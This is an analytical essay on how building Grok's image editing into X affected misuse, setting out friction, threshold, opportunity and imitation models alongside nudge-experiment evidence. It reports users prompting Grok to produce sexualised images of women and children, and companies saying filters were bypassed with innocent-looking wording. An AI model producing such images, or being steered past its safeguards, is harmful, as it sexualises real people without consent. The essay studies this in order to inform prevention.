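# How Much Easier Access Raises Misuse When AI Is Built Into Mass Platforms

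## The question, the terms and the case that raised it

Grok is the AI chatbot of the company xAI. It is available in its own app, on its website and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which has shared a parent company with xAI since March 2025. On 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on photos across X, including those posted by other people. Users could already ask the @Grok account, in a public reply to a post, to alter its picture. Over the following days, people used Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photos on a scale that drew in regulators on several continents. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, cites a Reuters count of 102 public requests for bikini edits within ten minutes on 2 January, and later estimates of the total run into the millions.

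Little of this technology was new. Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, points out that Grok had been able to make such images since xAI launched its image model Grok Imagine, and that its safeguards had been weak from the start. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated the companies under Canada's private-sector privacy law. The detailed chronology in the findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), dates Grok Imagine to July 2025 and lists no new image model between then and the end of the year. The main change in late December was that people could reach the function more easily. This raises the general question of how much misuse rises when access gets easier but a model's abilities and safeguards stay the same.

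### Terms

Friction is the time, effort, money, skill, searching or risk of being identified involved in getting a result. A website that makes visitors wait in a queue and then buy credits has friction. A safeguard is a refusal, filter or block meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. People who persist can get past friction to the result, but a working safeguard prevents them from getting it. In May 2025 a press investigation showed that @Grok was answering requests to undress women and posting the results publicly. It then began to decline these requests, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. This was a change in the safeguard and not in friction, because the account was as easy to reach as before.

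Capability is what a model can produce when someone asks it competently, regardless of who asks or where the model is offered. When xAI replaced its earlier image model, Aurora, with Grok Imagine, edited pictures kept the original face more faithfully. That was a gain in capability on the app, the website and X.

Embedding means building an AI function into a service people already use, so they don't need a separate site, app or account. The @Grok account is an example. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind non-consensual AI images and separates the model from the interfaces people use to reach it and the channels through which images spread. One model can have several interfaces, so closing one may leave the others open. In these terms, capability belongs to the model, and embedding places an interface inside a distribution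 channel.

The access effect is the change in the volume of misuse when ease of access changes while capability and safeguards stay the same. Let M(a, c, s) be the number of abusive images people make in a month at ease of access a, capability c and safeguards s. When access goes from a₀ to an easier a₁, the effect as a multiple is

M(a₁, c, s) / M(a₀, c, s).

A value of 1 would mean that ease makes no difference, and a value of 10 that the same model behind the same filters produces ten times the abuse. M has to cover every tool, not only the one that became easier to use, because if people switch to X from a specialised site, abuse on X rises but the total does not. Closing a route can also cause displacement, where harmful activity moves to another place, tool or time.

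A confounder is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. Publicity is an obvious one here. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* reproduces a 25 December post in which Elon Musk, who runs both companies, urged his followers to try Grok's image editing. Some of the people who then tried it might have done so without a new button.

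Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. If novices with a chatbot get further through a dangerous laboratory procedure than novices with a search engine, the difference is uplift. This comparison assumes that people already have the tool. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing alternatives allow. For Grok, it is the abuse that would not have happened if people had only had the older tools.

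A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered image or video that sexualises a real person without consent. The studies of Grok count sexualised images, a wider category that includes images of people in underwear or swimwear. The researchers usually did not establish consent, so these counts are not counts of sexual deepfakes.

### Three routes to the same image

Someone who wants to turn an ordinary photo of an acquaintance into a sexualised one can use a dedicated "nudify" site. They have to know that such sites exist, find one, and have the photo as a file to upload. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on online abuse, reviewed ten of these sites and found that there was often a queue and that processing often took a few minutes. The sites gave away a few images and then charged for credits. None verified age, though some had a pop-up asking whether the visitor was an adult.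 *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes the same credit model for bots on the messaging app Telegram. The finished image goes to the person who ordered it, who must take a further step to show it to anyone else.

None of this is very hard, and many people do it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 such websites, with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Direct visits, which do not pass through a search engine or a link on another site, made up 52.4% of traffic to the ten largest. That suggests many visitors already know where to go and no longer need to search. These figures date from 2026 and count visitors, not images, so they cannot serve as a baseline for December 2025. They do show that sexual deepfakes were not a specialist pursuit before they spread to a social network.

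Many people already have an account with a standalone chatbot, so they do not have to search for a disreputable site. They still have to leave the site or app where the photo is. 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* lists the steps as downloading the image, uploading it to a generator and describing the change. The main obstacle is usually the chatbot's safeguard, which is not always strong. Ding and colleagues cite *WIRED* reporting that people had used both ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. The result appears in a private conversation. With Grok's own app and website, other people can see it only if the user sends them a link.

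On a social network, the photo is already on the screen and the user is already logged in. X offered two main ways to edit the photo, and they worked differently.

The public reply was the older one. The @Grok account, which xAI operates, could generate images from March 2025 and edit them from about a month later. A user replied to a post, tagged @Grok and typed the change they wanted, and the account posted the altered picture in the same thread. Everyone who could see the thread could see the request and the result.

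The December 2025 "Edit Image" button let users edit a photo without posting a reply. According to PetaPixel, the user hovered over a photo, clicked the button, typed a request, and got the result within seconds. The person whose photo was edited received no notice and could not opt out. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada says the click took the user to Grok's own website, where they could download the image or post it on X.

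The features that made Grok notorious were split between two functions. The button took the least effort, but its results stayed private until the user posted them, whereas tagging Grok in a reply took slightly more effort and published every result. The two are separate enough that a setting X introduced later covers only the second. It lets users block edits of their photos only when someone requests them by tagging Grok in a reply, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

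This makes it harder to attribute the surge to the button. The Canadian commissioner concluded that the concerns arose primarily with @Grok on X, yet took this as evidence that the button heightened the risk. There may well be a link, since a button on every photo shows millions of people that editing is possible. But a user who followed the button to Grok's website and downloaded the result left nothing on X for outsiders to count, and xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate the number of such images on its standalone service.

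### What embedding changes

Embedding AI in a platform changes four things at once, though the platform could in principle change each separately. The most visible is the number of steps. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok*, X's mobile app had let users edit images in other people's posts since at least April 2025, but only through a press-and-hold menu that few would have come across. On the web, the button appeared as soon as the mouse passed over an image, so Roboin expected use to grow. The web button is about the closest example in this case of a change in friction alone.

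Embedding an image tool in a social platform also gives users photos to edit. A visitor to a nudify site has to bring a picture, whereas X users are already looking at other people's pictures. For its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 95% of the mentions of @Grok were replies to someone else's post. Not all of those requests were abusive, but they show how Grok's image function came to be used on other people's photos. If a platform let people edit only their own uploads, most legitimate uses would stay convenient, but abusers would lose much of this supply of photos.

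Building an AI tool into a mass platform also puts it within reach of more people. X reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, while xAI reported about 1.3 million in February 2026. The dates differ and the groups may overlap, so the comparison is rough. But if the same small share of each group misused an image editor, the larger group would produce nearly seven times as much abuse, even if no one had become more inclined to misuse it. That increase would need a different explanation from one caused by each user misusing the tool more often.

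The last change is that results can be public by default, as they were with @Grok. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* contrasts this with image tools such as ChatGPT Images, which do not publish what they make. Publishing an image makes it more harmful, because the person in it and people they know may see it. It may also lead to more images, since onlookers can see from each reply what to ask for and that it works.

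Accounts differ on whether the safeguards stayed fixed while all this changed. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the filters with innocent-looking wording. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. If the companies are right, knowledge of a workaround spread along with the new feature, and some of the rise came from failing safeguards rather than easier access. If AI Forensics is right, the safeguards were weak to begin with, and the case is better evidence about easy access to a poorly guarded model than about easy access in general.

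### Developer or platform

Who should prevent the abuse depends partly on the size of the access effect. If the effect is close to 1, it matters little where a platform puts the function, and prevention falls mostly to the model's developer, who can limit what the model produces. If the effect is large, each new placement is a separate risk, even for a model that has caused few problems elsewhere, and much of the responsibility falls on whoever chose that placement.

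xAI took the first view. Its privacy assessment covered Grok in general and left out @Grok, on the ground that the account was only "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because what @Grok makes goes to everyone in the thread, and held both companies accountable. The same assessment rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk and did not consider that a large number of users might make them. It treated misuse as the work of a few bad actors, whom limits on use without an account would slow down and make easier to identify. That is a judgement about friction, and xAI made it without asking what would happen when friction fell for everybody else.

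The European Commission's investigation, described in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), concerns the deployment of Grok's functions into X and whether X assessed the risks beforehand. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that they should have, since Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

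British law treats the same technology differently depending on where people use it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can investigate X for the spread of illegal images, but it cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). The case against X was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to the duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

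The European Union's new ban on nudification tools focuses instead on the AI system. It has applied since 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). It covers systems whose purpose is to make such images and systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). It also covers deployers, the organisations or people who use a system, but only when they use it to make such images (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). A platform that embeds another company's general-purpose image editor would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, though the Digital Services Act would still apply if the platform were very large.

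The distinction matters less in practice for Grok, because one parent company owns both the developer and the platform. It mattered more in August 2024, when X first offered image generation through Grok using a third party's model. In such an arrangement, the developer can strengthen the model's refusals, but the platform decides where the button goes and who sees the result.

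## Why easier access could multiply abuse, and why it might not

The number of abusive images people make with a tool in a month is the product of four terms:

volume = people exposed × share who attempt × attempts per person × share of attempts that succeed.

People count as exposed if they have access to the tool and know what it can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people are exposed, 0.1% of them try to misuse it, each makes five attempts, and 40% of the attempts succeed. The result is 2,000 images. Because the terms multiply, moderate changes compound. Doubling all four gives 32,000 images, sixteen times as many.

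Risk analysts already use formulas of this kind for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. It calls an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in the probability of success "efficacy uplift". Across its nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk.

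Their number of attackers combines how many people are exposed with the share of them who attempt an attack. Separating the two helps when AI is built into a platform, because the platform can multiply the number of people exposed without making anyone more inclined to abuse the AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which also models cyberattacks, includes a separate exposure term that depends on how a developer releases the model.

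A more capable model and an embedded one change different parts of the formula:

| Term | More capable model | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Little direct change | Can rise towards the platform's whole user base |
| Share who attempt | Rises if better results attract more people | Rises if lower cost attracts more people |
| Attempts per person | May fall, because people need fewer retries | May rise, because each attempt takes seconds |
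| Share of attempts that succeed | Rises | Little direct change, unless users can copy wording that worked for others |

Experts seem to be least sure about the factors that change most when AI is built into mass platforms. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate the effect of AI on one type of attack, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This is partly because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, cannot exceed 1.

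### Motivation and cost

The usual argument that the share of people who attempt misuse depends on its cost comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. Offenders can then have the same basic motivation as other people but different benefits and costs. Friction is one of these costs, since someone who spends half an hour looking for a nudify site could have used that time for something else.

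Becker noted that under nearly all theories of crime, a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment reduces offending, "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly". The theory likewise implies that friction reduces misuse, but not by how much, because that depends on how motivation varies across the population.

Suppose each person has a limit, the greatest difficulty they would accept to get an abusive image. Many people do not want such an image and would not try to get one however easy it was. Everyone else makes an attempt when their limit is above the actual difficulty. If F(x) is the share of people whose limit is x or lower, the share who attempt at difficulty x is 1 − F(x). Reducing the difficulty from x₀ to x₁ adds F(x₀) − F(x₁) to that share, which is the people whose limits lie between the two levels.

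The following example uses invented numbers and measures effort in minutes. Getting an image takes 30 minutes by the old route and one minute once the AI is built into the platform. Populations A and B each contain 100,000 people.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Would spend more than 30 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| Would spend more than 1 minute but no more than 30 | 10 | 900 |
| Would spend 1 minute at most, or would never do it | 99,890 | 99,000 |
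| **People who attempt at a cost of 30 minutes** | 100 | 100 |
| **People who attempt at a cost of 1 minute** | 110 | 1,000 |
| **Change** | 10% more | Ten times as many |

Population A has a few committed abusers and almost nobody else who would try abuse if it were easier. Population B has the same number of committed abusers and a larger group who would try it if it were easier. Even in B, 99% of people make no attempt. Before access gets easier, both populations have exactly 100 abusers, so a company that counted abusers before a launch could not tell which population it had.

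If everyone makes the same number of images, the volume in population B also rises tenfold. That is unlikely, because newcomers are by definition less motivated. If the 100 committed abusers make 20 images a month each and the 900 newcomers make two each, the total rises from 2,000 to 3,800, which is less than double. But the committed abusers may make more once each image takes a minute. If they go from 20 to 60 a month and newcomers still make two, even population A, with only 10 newcomers, reaches 6,020 images, three times the original volume.

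These two kinds of growth call for different responses. A cap on edits per account would restrain a committed few who make dozens of images, but it would do little about a large number of people who make two each. Refusals may be more effective against casual users. Someone willing to spend only two minutes is likely to give up when the model declines, whereas a committed abuser will try other wordings. Even a weak safeguard could therefore prevent a good deal of casual abuse.

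Building AI into a platform does not necessarily remove every deterrent to misuse. Tagging @Grok in a reply saved time but attached the request to an account that anyone could look up. For someone using their own name, that might have been a stronger deterrent than having to spend half an hour on a nudify site, though a pseudonymous account removes much of the risk. Becker cites a widespread view that the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of punishment does. If that holds here, making requesters easier to identify could offset some of the effect of saving them time.

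### When the price is zero

The threshold model treats cost as a smooth quantity, but cutting the price to nothing may have an especially large effect. In an experiment, Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007) let people choose between an ordinary chocolate and a better, more expensive one. They then lowered both prices by the same amount, which made the ordinary chocolate free. Demand shifted strongly towards the free chocolate, even though the difference in price was the same. According to *Zero price effect*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, the effect is stronger for things people buy for pleasure. The usual explanation is that people feel more positively about a free option because it seems to have no downside.

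Nudify sites also give away a few images, so a zero price cannot explain why someone would make a first image on X rather than on one of those sites. It could explain why they go on to make a tenth, if the embedded tool stays free. Even this is uncertain, because the chocolate experiment tested price, not effort, and the choice harmed nobody. Experiments on small obstacles, covered in the next section, are better evidence of how people respond to small changes in effort.

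### Opportunity as a cause

Some criminologists go further than Becker and treat opportunity as itself a cause of crime. In 1979 Cohen and Felson proposed the routine activity approach, which holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the act, such as a neighbour. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) infer that crime can rise without more offenders or stronger motives if there are more targets, or if offenders can reach them more easily when no guardian is present.

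Their main historical example is the rise in burglary in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale. Lighter goods were easier to carry away, and more homes stood empty during the day as more women took full-time jobs. So much else changed over those two decades that the correlation is not strong evidence for any one cause, but it shows how an ordinary consumer product could affect crime even though nobody designed it with crime in mind.

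Felson and Clarke say that a target's risk depends on its value to the offender, its inertia (how hard it is to move), its visibility and its accessibility. Photos on a social network have no inertia and are in plain view, and an edit button makes them accessible to anyone who wants to alter them. They also argue that a shop that makes stealing easy causes more crime because more people steal and each thief becomes more efficient. In the formula above, both the share who attempt and the number of successful attempts per person go up.

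Felson and Clarke describe some early experiments that suggest real populations look more like B than A. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat on tests, lie about the cheating and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. But these were children committing minor transgressions, and adults may be much less evenly tempted to sexualise a photo of someone they know.

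Under opportunity theory, publicity could either encourage or discourage abuse. People reading a thread could act as guardians by objecting to a request or reporting it, or they could be an audience to perform for. Felson and Clarke cite laboratory studies in which young men insulted in front of others tended to respond aggressively, but were less likely to when more women and middle-aged people were present. By analogy, misuse of the same public function might draw disapproval in one part of a network and encouragement in another.

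### Imitation and public results

The discussion so far has assumed that each person decides alone. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) analysed decisions that depend on what other people do, with riots as the main example. Joining a riot becomes less risky as the riot grows, because the chance of arrest falls. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits to that person of joining outweigh the drawbacks.

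He imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody follows the first rioter, and the riot ends with one participant even though the two crowds are almost identical.

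In general, if r(t) is the proportion who have joined by time t and F(x) is now the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

The process stops once everyone whose threshold has been met has joined. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". We therefore can't infer from a large number of abusive images that most of the people who made them were strongly inclined to do so, or from a quiet period that a population has little inclination to abuse.

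Public replies on X could set off a process like this, since they showed onlookers what worked and how many others were asking openly. As that number grew, a user might reasonably think the platform was less likely to single out their account. A tool that returns its results privately gives other users none of this information, however easy it is to use, though they might still learn of the practice from friends or the news.

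Imitation could also add to the volume of abuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every 100 public images prompt 50 more, those 50 prompt another 25, and so on. The total approaches 200. If every 100 images prompt 90 more instead, the total approaches 1,000. In this example, a moderate increase in how readily people copy one another multiplies the volume by five, even though the tool and the number of people who would have started on their own stay the same.

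Granovetter's model, which he did not test against data, assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups in which people might occasionally join before their threshold was met or hold back after it was. A little randomness made the outcome less sensitive to the exact make-up of the group and let cascades begin without an instigator. Both effects grew with group size, so on a platform with millions of users, the absence of one particular person would rarely stop a cascade.

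The outcome on a platform is still hard to predict. People on X see only the posts that reach their own feeds, not what the whole crowd is doing. Macy and Evtushenko quote Granovetter's warning that, when the balance is unstable, the pattern of social ties may matter more than individual preferences. Two launches with equally easy access, the same model and the same safeguards could produce quite different amounts of abuse, depending on who saw the early results. The effect of easier access measured on one platform might not carry over to another.

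### Reasons to expect a small effect

One objection is that people who badly want such images could already make them. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that malicious users could always produce fake pornography in Photoshop. By July 2020, before the current generation of image tools, users of one Telegram group had publicly shared more than 100,000 deepfakes. The traffic to nudify sites described in the previous section also supports this objection. If nearly everyone who would ever use these tools already does, the population resembles A, and another convenient tool adds few abusers.

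Kapoor and Narayanan accept that generative AI greatly reduces the time and money an abuser has to spend, and add that it has made fake videos possible on a personal laptop. Their objection is therefore strongest for still images and committed abusers, and has little bearing on people who would never have learned Photoshop or looked for a disreputable site.

Demand may also be limited. If most people would never make such an image, the share who try will soon stop rising, however easy the tool becomes. Interest may also fade. Felson and Clarke describe a life cycle in which theft of a product increases as it reaches the mass market, then falls once most people who want one have it. Pocket calculators, for example, are no longer worth stealing. The comparison is imperfect, because thieves lose interest when a product becomes cheap to buy, whereas an abuser may want an image of one particular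 person. But people who try a new function out of curiosity may well stop after a week or two.

Displacement could also account for much of an apparent increase. If people make 1,000 images with an embedded tool but would have made 800 of them on other sites, the total has risen by only 200. According to Clarke, reducing opportunities for crime should mean less crime if opportunity causes it, but should simply move crime elsewhere if opportunity only determines when and where it happens.

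Felson and Clarke report that evaluations of crime prevention have usually found little displacement and have never found it to be complete. These evaluations are an imperfect guide to what happens when an easier tool launches, because they mostly study the effects of removing an opportunity. An offender who loses a convenient method has to accept a worse one or give up, and many give up. Someone who is offered a more convenient method has good reason to switch. People might therefore move readily from nudify sites to a social network that offers the same function, even if few would move back after the network removed it.

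### When one product makes and distributes the image

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that in disinformation, getting a false image into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does nothing to reduce that cost. Their example is a crude fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly affected the stock market. A digital artist could have made a better one in ten minutes. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark and looked like a news organisation, and because several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. They apply similar reasoning to phishing emails, which have to get past spam filters and browser protections however well written they are.

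They make an exception for sexual deepfakes, which do serious harm even without spreading widely. An image sent to one employer or classmate may be enough. The bottleneck argument therefore never justified dismissing this kind of abuse, even when the tools that made the images could not distribute them.

A function like the @Grok account also undermines the argument's premise, because it publishes the images it makes. How much this matters depends on the audience the abuser needs. A propagandist has to reach many strangers, which a reply under someone else's post usually won't do. A harasser wants the image to be seen by the person in the photo and people who know that person, who are likely to be reading the thread. Embedding therefore removes much more of the distribution bottleneck for harassment than for disinformation.

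The volume formula leaves out the added harm of publishing an image, so a platform could cause more harm even if the number of images did not rise. The private "Edit Image" button and the public reply therefore need separate assessments.

### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true at once, for different people or at different stages, but they lead to different predictions about the effect of easier access.

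| Account | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| Committed few (population A) | Few new abusers. Any increase comes mainly from existing abusers making more images. |
| Many people near the margin (population B) | Many first-time abusers who make a few images each. Even a small obstacle puts a large share of them off. |
| Zero price | Introducing a small charge reduces use more than raising an existing charge by the same amount. |
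| Opportunity | Abuse is highest where other people's photos are in view and nobody intervenes. Closing an easy route lowers the total across all tools. |
| Imitation | Requests cluster around visible examples and resemble them. An equally easy tool with private results leads to much less abuse. |
| Displacement | Use of other tools falls as use of the new one rises. The total changes little. |
| Distribution bottleneck | For disinformation, more images do not bring a matching rise in harm unless the tool also helps them reach people. |

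Timing can also help separate the effect of easier access from that of imitation, though not conclusively. If only ease of use matters, abuse should jump as soon as people learn that the tool has become easier to use, then level off. If users also imitate each other, abuse should keep growing for days or weeks as some users' abuse prompts others to join in. News coverage can produce a similar pattern, however, so a gradual rise on X would not prove that users were copying each other.

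What happens when access becomes harder again may be more informative. If the newcomers came only because access was easy, they should stop when it becomes harder. Imitation could have a more lasting effect, since people who have learned that such images are easy to make, and have seen many others make them, may look for another tool. A return to the old volume across all tools would therefore favour ease of access as the explanation, provided the company had not strengthened its safeguards at the same time.

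## Experiments on small obstacles, prompts and defaults

Randomised experiments can measure how many people a small obstacle stops, which the threshold model does not predict. They can do this because the people who meet the obstacle and those who don't are otherwise alike on average. Most of the relevant experiments test nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or altering the financial incentives much. Examples include reminder letters, calorie labels and pre-ticked boxes. Nudges usually promote something desirable, such as saving or vaccination, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse.

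### The average effect of a nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies, with about 2.1 million participants. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the nudged and comparison groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average d was 0.43, corrected from the 0.45 first published. If behaviour follows a bell curve, this means that the average nudged person does more of the desired behaviour than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

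The effects of individual nudges varied widely around this average, and Mertens and colleagues expected about 15% of nudges to backfire. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. This bias inflates averages most when studies are small, because a small study usually reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect is large, whether the effect is real or due to chance.

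Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They averaged several statistical models of how unsuccessful results might have gone missing, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The overall average fell from 0.43 to 0.04, at which the average nudged person does more of the behaviour than about 52% of the comparison group. The effect of the correction differed by type of nudge:

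| Type of nudge | Example | Average d before correction | Average d after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Pre-selecting an option, or changing the effort it takes | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues found evidence against any average effect for information and assistance. For structure, the corrected average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data gave little evidence for or against an effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average for structure rose to 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

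*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and also found an average effect close to zero. Individual nudges can still work even when the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that effects vary widely between nudges under both corrections, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the analysis by Maier and colleagues and 0.5 in the other. With an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, more than one nudge in ten would have a true effect above 0.4.

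The same article questions the near-zero average. About 91% of the results are positive. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so they imply that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Replication Index estimates that the positive results have an average true effect of 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60), using a method that includes only those results and does not assume a bell curve.

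Some critics think any such average is of little use. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, on the blog Data Colada, that meta-analyses of nudging often include invalid tests and combine results that are not comparable. This matters here because a reminder to save for retirement and a button on a photo are both called nudges but have little else in common.

Broader reviews have also found small average effects after correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials of incentives, nudges and similar measures. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, still clearly above zero, and effects again varied a good deal. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues,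 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after a similar correction.

Another way to deal with publication bias is to obtain every trial an organisation has run. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) did this in *RCTs to Scale* for two American nudge units, teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. Their analysis covered 126 trials and 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action, such as enrolling in a savings plan, by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2% to 18.6%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average rise was 8.7 points, from 26.0% to 34.7%.

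In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The median academic trial had 484 people in each nudged group, whereas the median nudge-unit trial had about 10,000. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

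In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure, while people who worked professionally on nudges came close, at 1.95. Even well-informed people can misjudge the effect of a small change if they have read mostly about successes.

The effect on misuse that these averages imply depends on whether they are applied as percentage points or as relative increases. Suppose that 0.1% of users misuse a tool. If easier access added 1.4 percentage points, as the units' nudges did, misuse would rise fifteenfold, to 1.5%. If it raised misuse by 8%, the same result in relative terms, the rate would be only 0.108%. Trials of common, harmless behaviour can't show which calculation applies to rare, harmful behaviour.

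### Why defaults and effort may matter more than reminders

A reminder doesn't make a task easier, so it helps only people who notice it and who would have acted if they had remembered. A default determines what happens to people who do nothing, so it can affect even those who never think about the choice. Reducing the effort a task takes helps people who want the result, but not enough to take the trouble. These are the people near the margin in the threshold model, so trials that change the effort required are more relevant to embedding than trials of reminders.

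Before any correction for publication bias, Mertens and colleagues found that defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62. They also describe a study of organ donation in Europe, which found that registration rates were nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that register people as donors unless they object than in countries where people have to sign up. Countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The rates in countries that register people by default also include people who made no decision.

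Some of the best evidence on effort concerns food. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis of healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. Changing what people have in front of them can also have a large effect. Replication Index describes a cafeteria experiment in which customers ate more on days when the staff served larger portions. The published effect size for the main dish was an enormous 3.08, partly because many customers finished their plates and so ate exactly the same amount. For the whole meal, it was a more believable 0.80.

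These findings don't prove that changing defaults or the effort required works better in general than other nudges. After correction, the average effect of structural nudges was larger than that of the other types, but it may still be zero. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, and the nudge units had tested only two, because the agencies' rules and practices largely ruled them out. The units' 1.4-point effect comes mostly from reminders, simpler wording and comparisons with other people, so it is weak evidence of what happens when someone removes several steps from a task.

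In the Grok case, the evidence on effort applies to requests for abusive images, because a user still has to ask for one. The evidence on defaults applies to the settings around those requests, such as public results and photos that were open to editing. If people seldom change defaults, a setting that lets them block edits will leave most photos unprotected, even if many of their owners would object.

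*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option, and that it matters little whether they know about the nudge or whether they decide automatically or after thinking. If that holds for misuse, an edit button would have little effect on most users and a much larger one on those who already had some wish to make such an image.

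### A prompt before an offensive reply

The prompts and warnings in the next two experiments let people continue, so they are friction rather than safeguards. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested one in 2021 while working for Twitter (now X), and reported the trial in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). When users tried to post a reply in English that an algorithm rated as offensive, Twitter asked them whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged.

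The trial lasted six weeks and included 219,052 users who had written at least one such reply. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to see the prompt, up to twice a day, and never showed it to the rest. The main outcome, the number of offensive replies each user sent, averaged 6.20 without the prompt and 5.80 with it, a fall of 6.4%. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt did not simply make people post less.

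Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. When the researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals, they judged 37 to be less offensive, 60 equally offensive and three more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. The researchers measured the outcome with the same algorithm that triggered the prompt, so some of the 6.4% may reflect disguised wording that the algorithm missed. Outside raters found about a third of revised replies inoffensive, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

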